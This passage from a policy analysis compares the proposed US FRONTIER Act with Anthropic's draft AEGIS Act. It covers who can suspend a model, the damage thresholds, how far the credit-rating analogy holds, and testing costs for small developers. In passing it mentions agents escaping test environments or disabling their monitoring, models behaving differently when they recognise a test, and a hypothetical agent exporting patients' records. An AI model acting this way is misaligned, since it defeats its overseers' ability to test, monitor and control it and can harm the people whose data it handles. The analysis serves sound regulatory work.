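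The bill is not law and may change considerably. It was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text was not out by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trahan may advance it without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain while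 a Republican is president, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, which would apply to Anthropic itself. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises its terms.

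| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside examiners | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Frequency of examination | At least every six months | Periodic |
| Payment | Rules to follow in regulations | Developer may pay, if the amount doesn't depend on the result |
| Sources of risk that justify suspension | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, cyberattacks, serious autonomous crimes, evasion of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control |
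| Who can suspend a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Both bills allow suspension only if the risk is imminent and threatens more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that exported the records of every patient in a drug trial would probably fall far short of that threshold. Anthropic's draft also requires a court order. Its list of hazards is shorter, so a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would apparently not qualify for suspension.

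A judge protects a company from a hasty or political decision. Anthropic has a particular reason to want this protection. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Washington's export controls forced the company to shut off access to two models on 12 June, and that it restored access on 1 July. But a court takes time, and a judge without technical staff would have to decide whether a catastrophe was imminent on evidence that experts dispute. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and gives the developer a hearing within weeks, with court review after a final order. This sequence seems better suited to a danger that could arise in days.

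Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. But the draft may cover more companies. The policy framework behind it covers developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's verifier requirement sets higher thresholds and applies only to companies that meet both. In early November, Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft.

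Neither proposal requires a second independent evaluator. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its framework, asks developers to engage "at least one".

### Where the comparison with credit ratings fails

Bank supervisors can check credit ratings because borrowers default often. If an agency expects 1 percent of 1,000 borrowers to default in a year, a supervisor should see about ten defaults. If the true rate is ten times higher, the supervisor will see about 100, and the error will be obvious.

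Catastrophes provide no such check. Suppose a verifier judges that each leading model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, but the true figure is one in 100. If 20 such models are in use for five years, there is a 37 percent chance that no catastrophe happens, compared with 90 percent if the verifier was right. Five years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the verifier was competent. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but for the worst hazards, those outcomes may come too rarely or too late to hold verifiers accountable.

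Near misses, such as agents escaping a test environment or disabling their monitoring, are much more common than catastrophes, so they can provide some of the missing evidence about how well a verifier predicts failures. A verifier that repeatedly fails to foresee them deserves to lose its licence. But nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two have the same causes.

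Banks also hold capital in case a rating is wrong. If a rating is somewhat too high, the bank holds somewhat too little capital against that asset, but its other capital can usually absorb the loss. AI developers could carry insurance or set money aside to compensate victims of a moderate accident. However, a pandemic could cost more than any company owns, and money can't reverse deaths. The nearest equivalent to a capital buffer is a set of defences outside the developer that still work after a dangerous model is deployed. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Such defences also protect people from hazards that were never tested for and from models that American regulators never see.

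A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A bond's terms stay the same during a rating, although its issuer may tidy up its accounts and a downgrade can worsen the issuer's finances. A model also changes after the test, as developers update it and customers give it new tools. A credit rating can go out of date too, but usually because the borrower's circumstances have changed rather than the bond itself.

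### What the safeguards cost

Every additional test can delay a release. Running two tests at once shortens the delay if there are enough qualified testers, but the default for untested hazards could last for years if nobody can agree on a test for loss of control. Delay costs money and can also reduce safety, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders fix them. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this delay by not requiring approval, so it can't reliably stop a dangerous model before its release.

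Secrecy makes tests harder to game, but it also makes it harder to check the testers' work. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers publish their verifiers' reports but may remove trade secrets and details that affect security. Officials can see the full text and order a review of excessive cuts. The public can't use freedom of information law to get the removed text, so people may learn that a verifier was satisfied without learning why.

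The amended rule also gives officials many more decisions to make. They choose which tests to accept, which customers count as vetted and when to loosen a restriction. The FRONTIER Act's general standard leaves even more to judgment, because large expected benefits can justify a large risk and the bill gives no method for comparing the two. One verifier might give heavy weight to a possible cancer cure that another ignores as speculation. Written reasons, time limits on restrictions and a right of appeal would reduce this discretion somewhat, but decisions would still be less predictable than under a pass mark.

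Fixed testing costs burden small developers most. A $5 million set of tests would take 0.05% of a $10 billion AI budget but a quarter of a $20 million one. A regulator could pay for the tests or share results between products built on the same model. The FRONTIER Act instead exempts smaller companies from the verifier requirement. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that it would focus on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

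Exemptions by size rest on the assumption that danger comes with money and computing power. The bill would not count a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however capable it is. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold, according to an account the company's Jared Kaplan gave in December. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If models could also qualify by capability, as they can in the EU, the bill would cover capable models below the threshold, but it would also cover any small company that built one.
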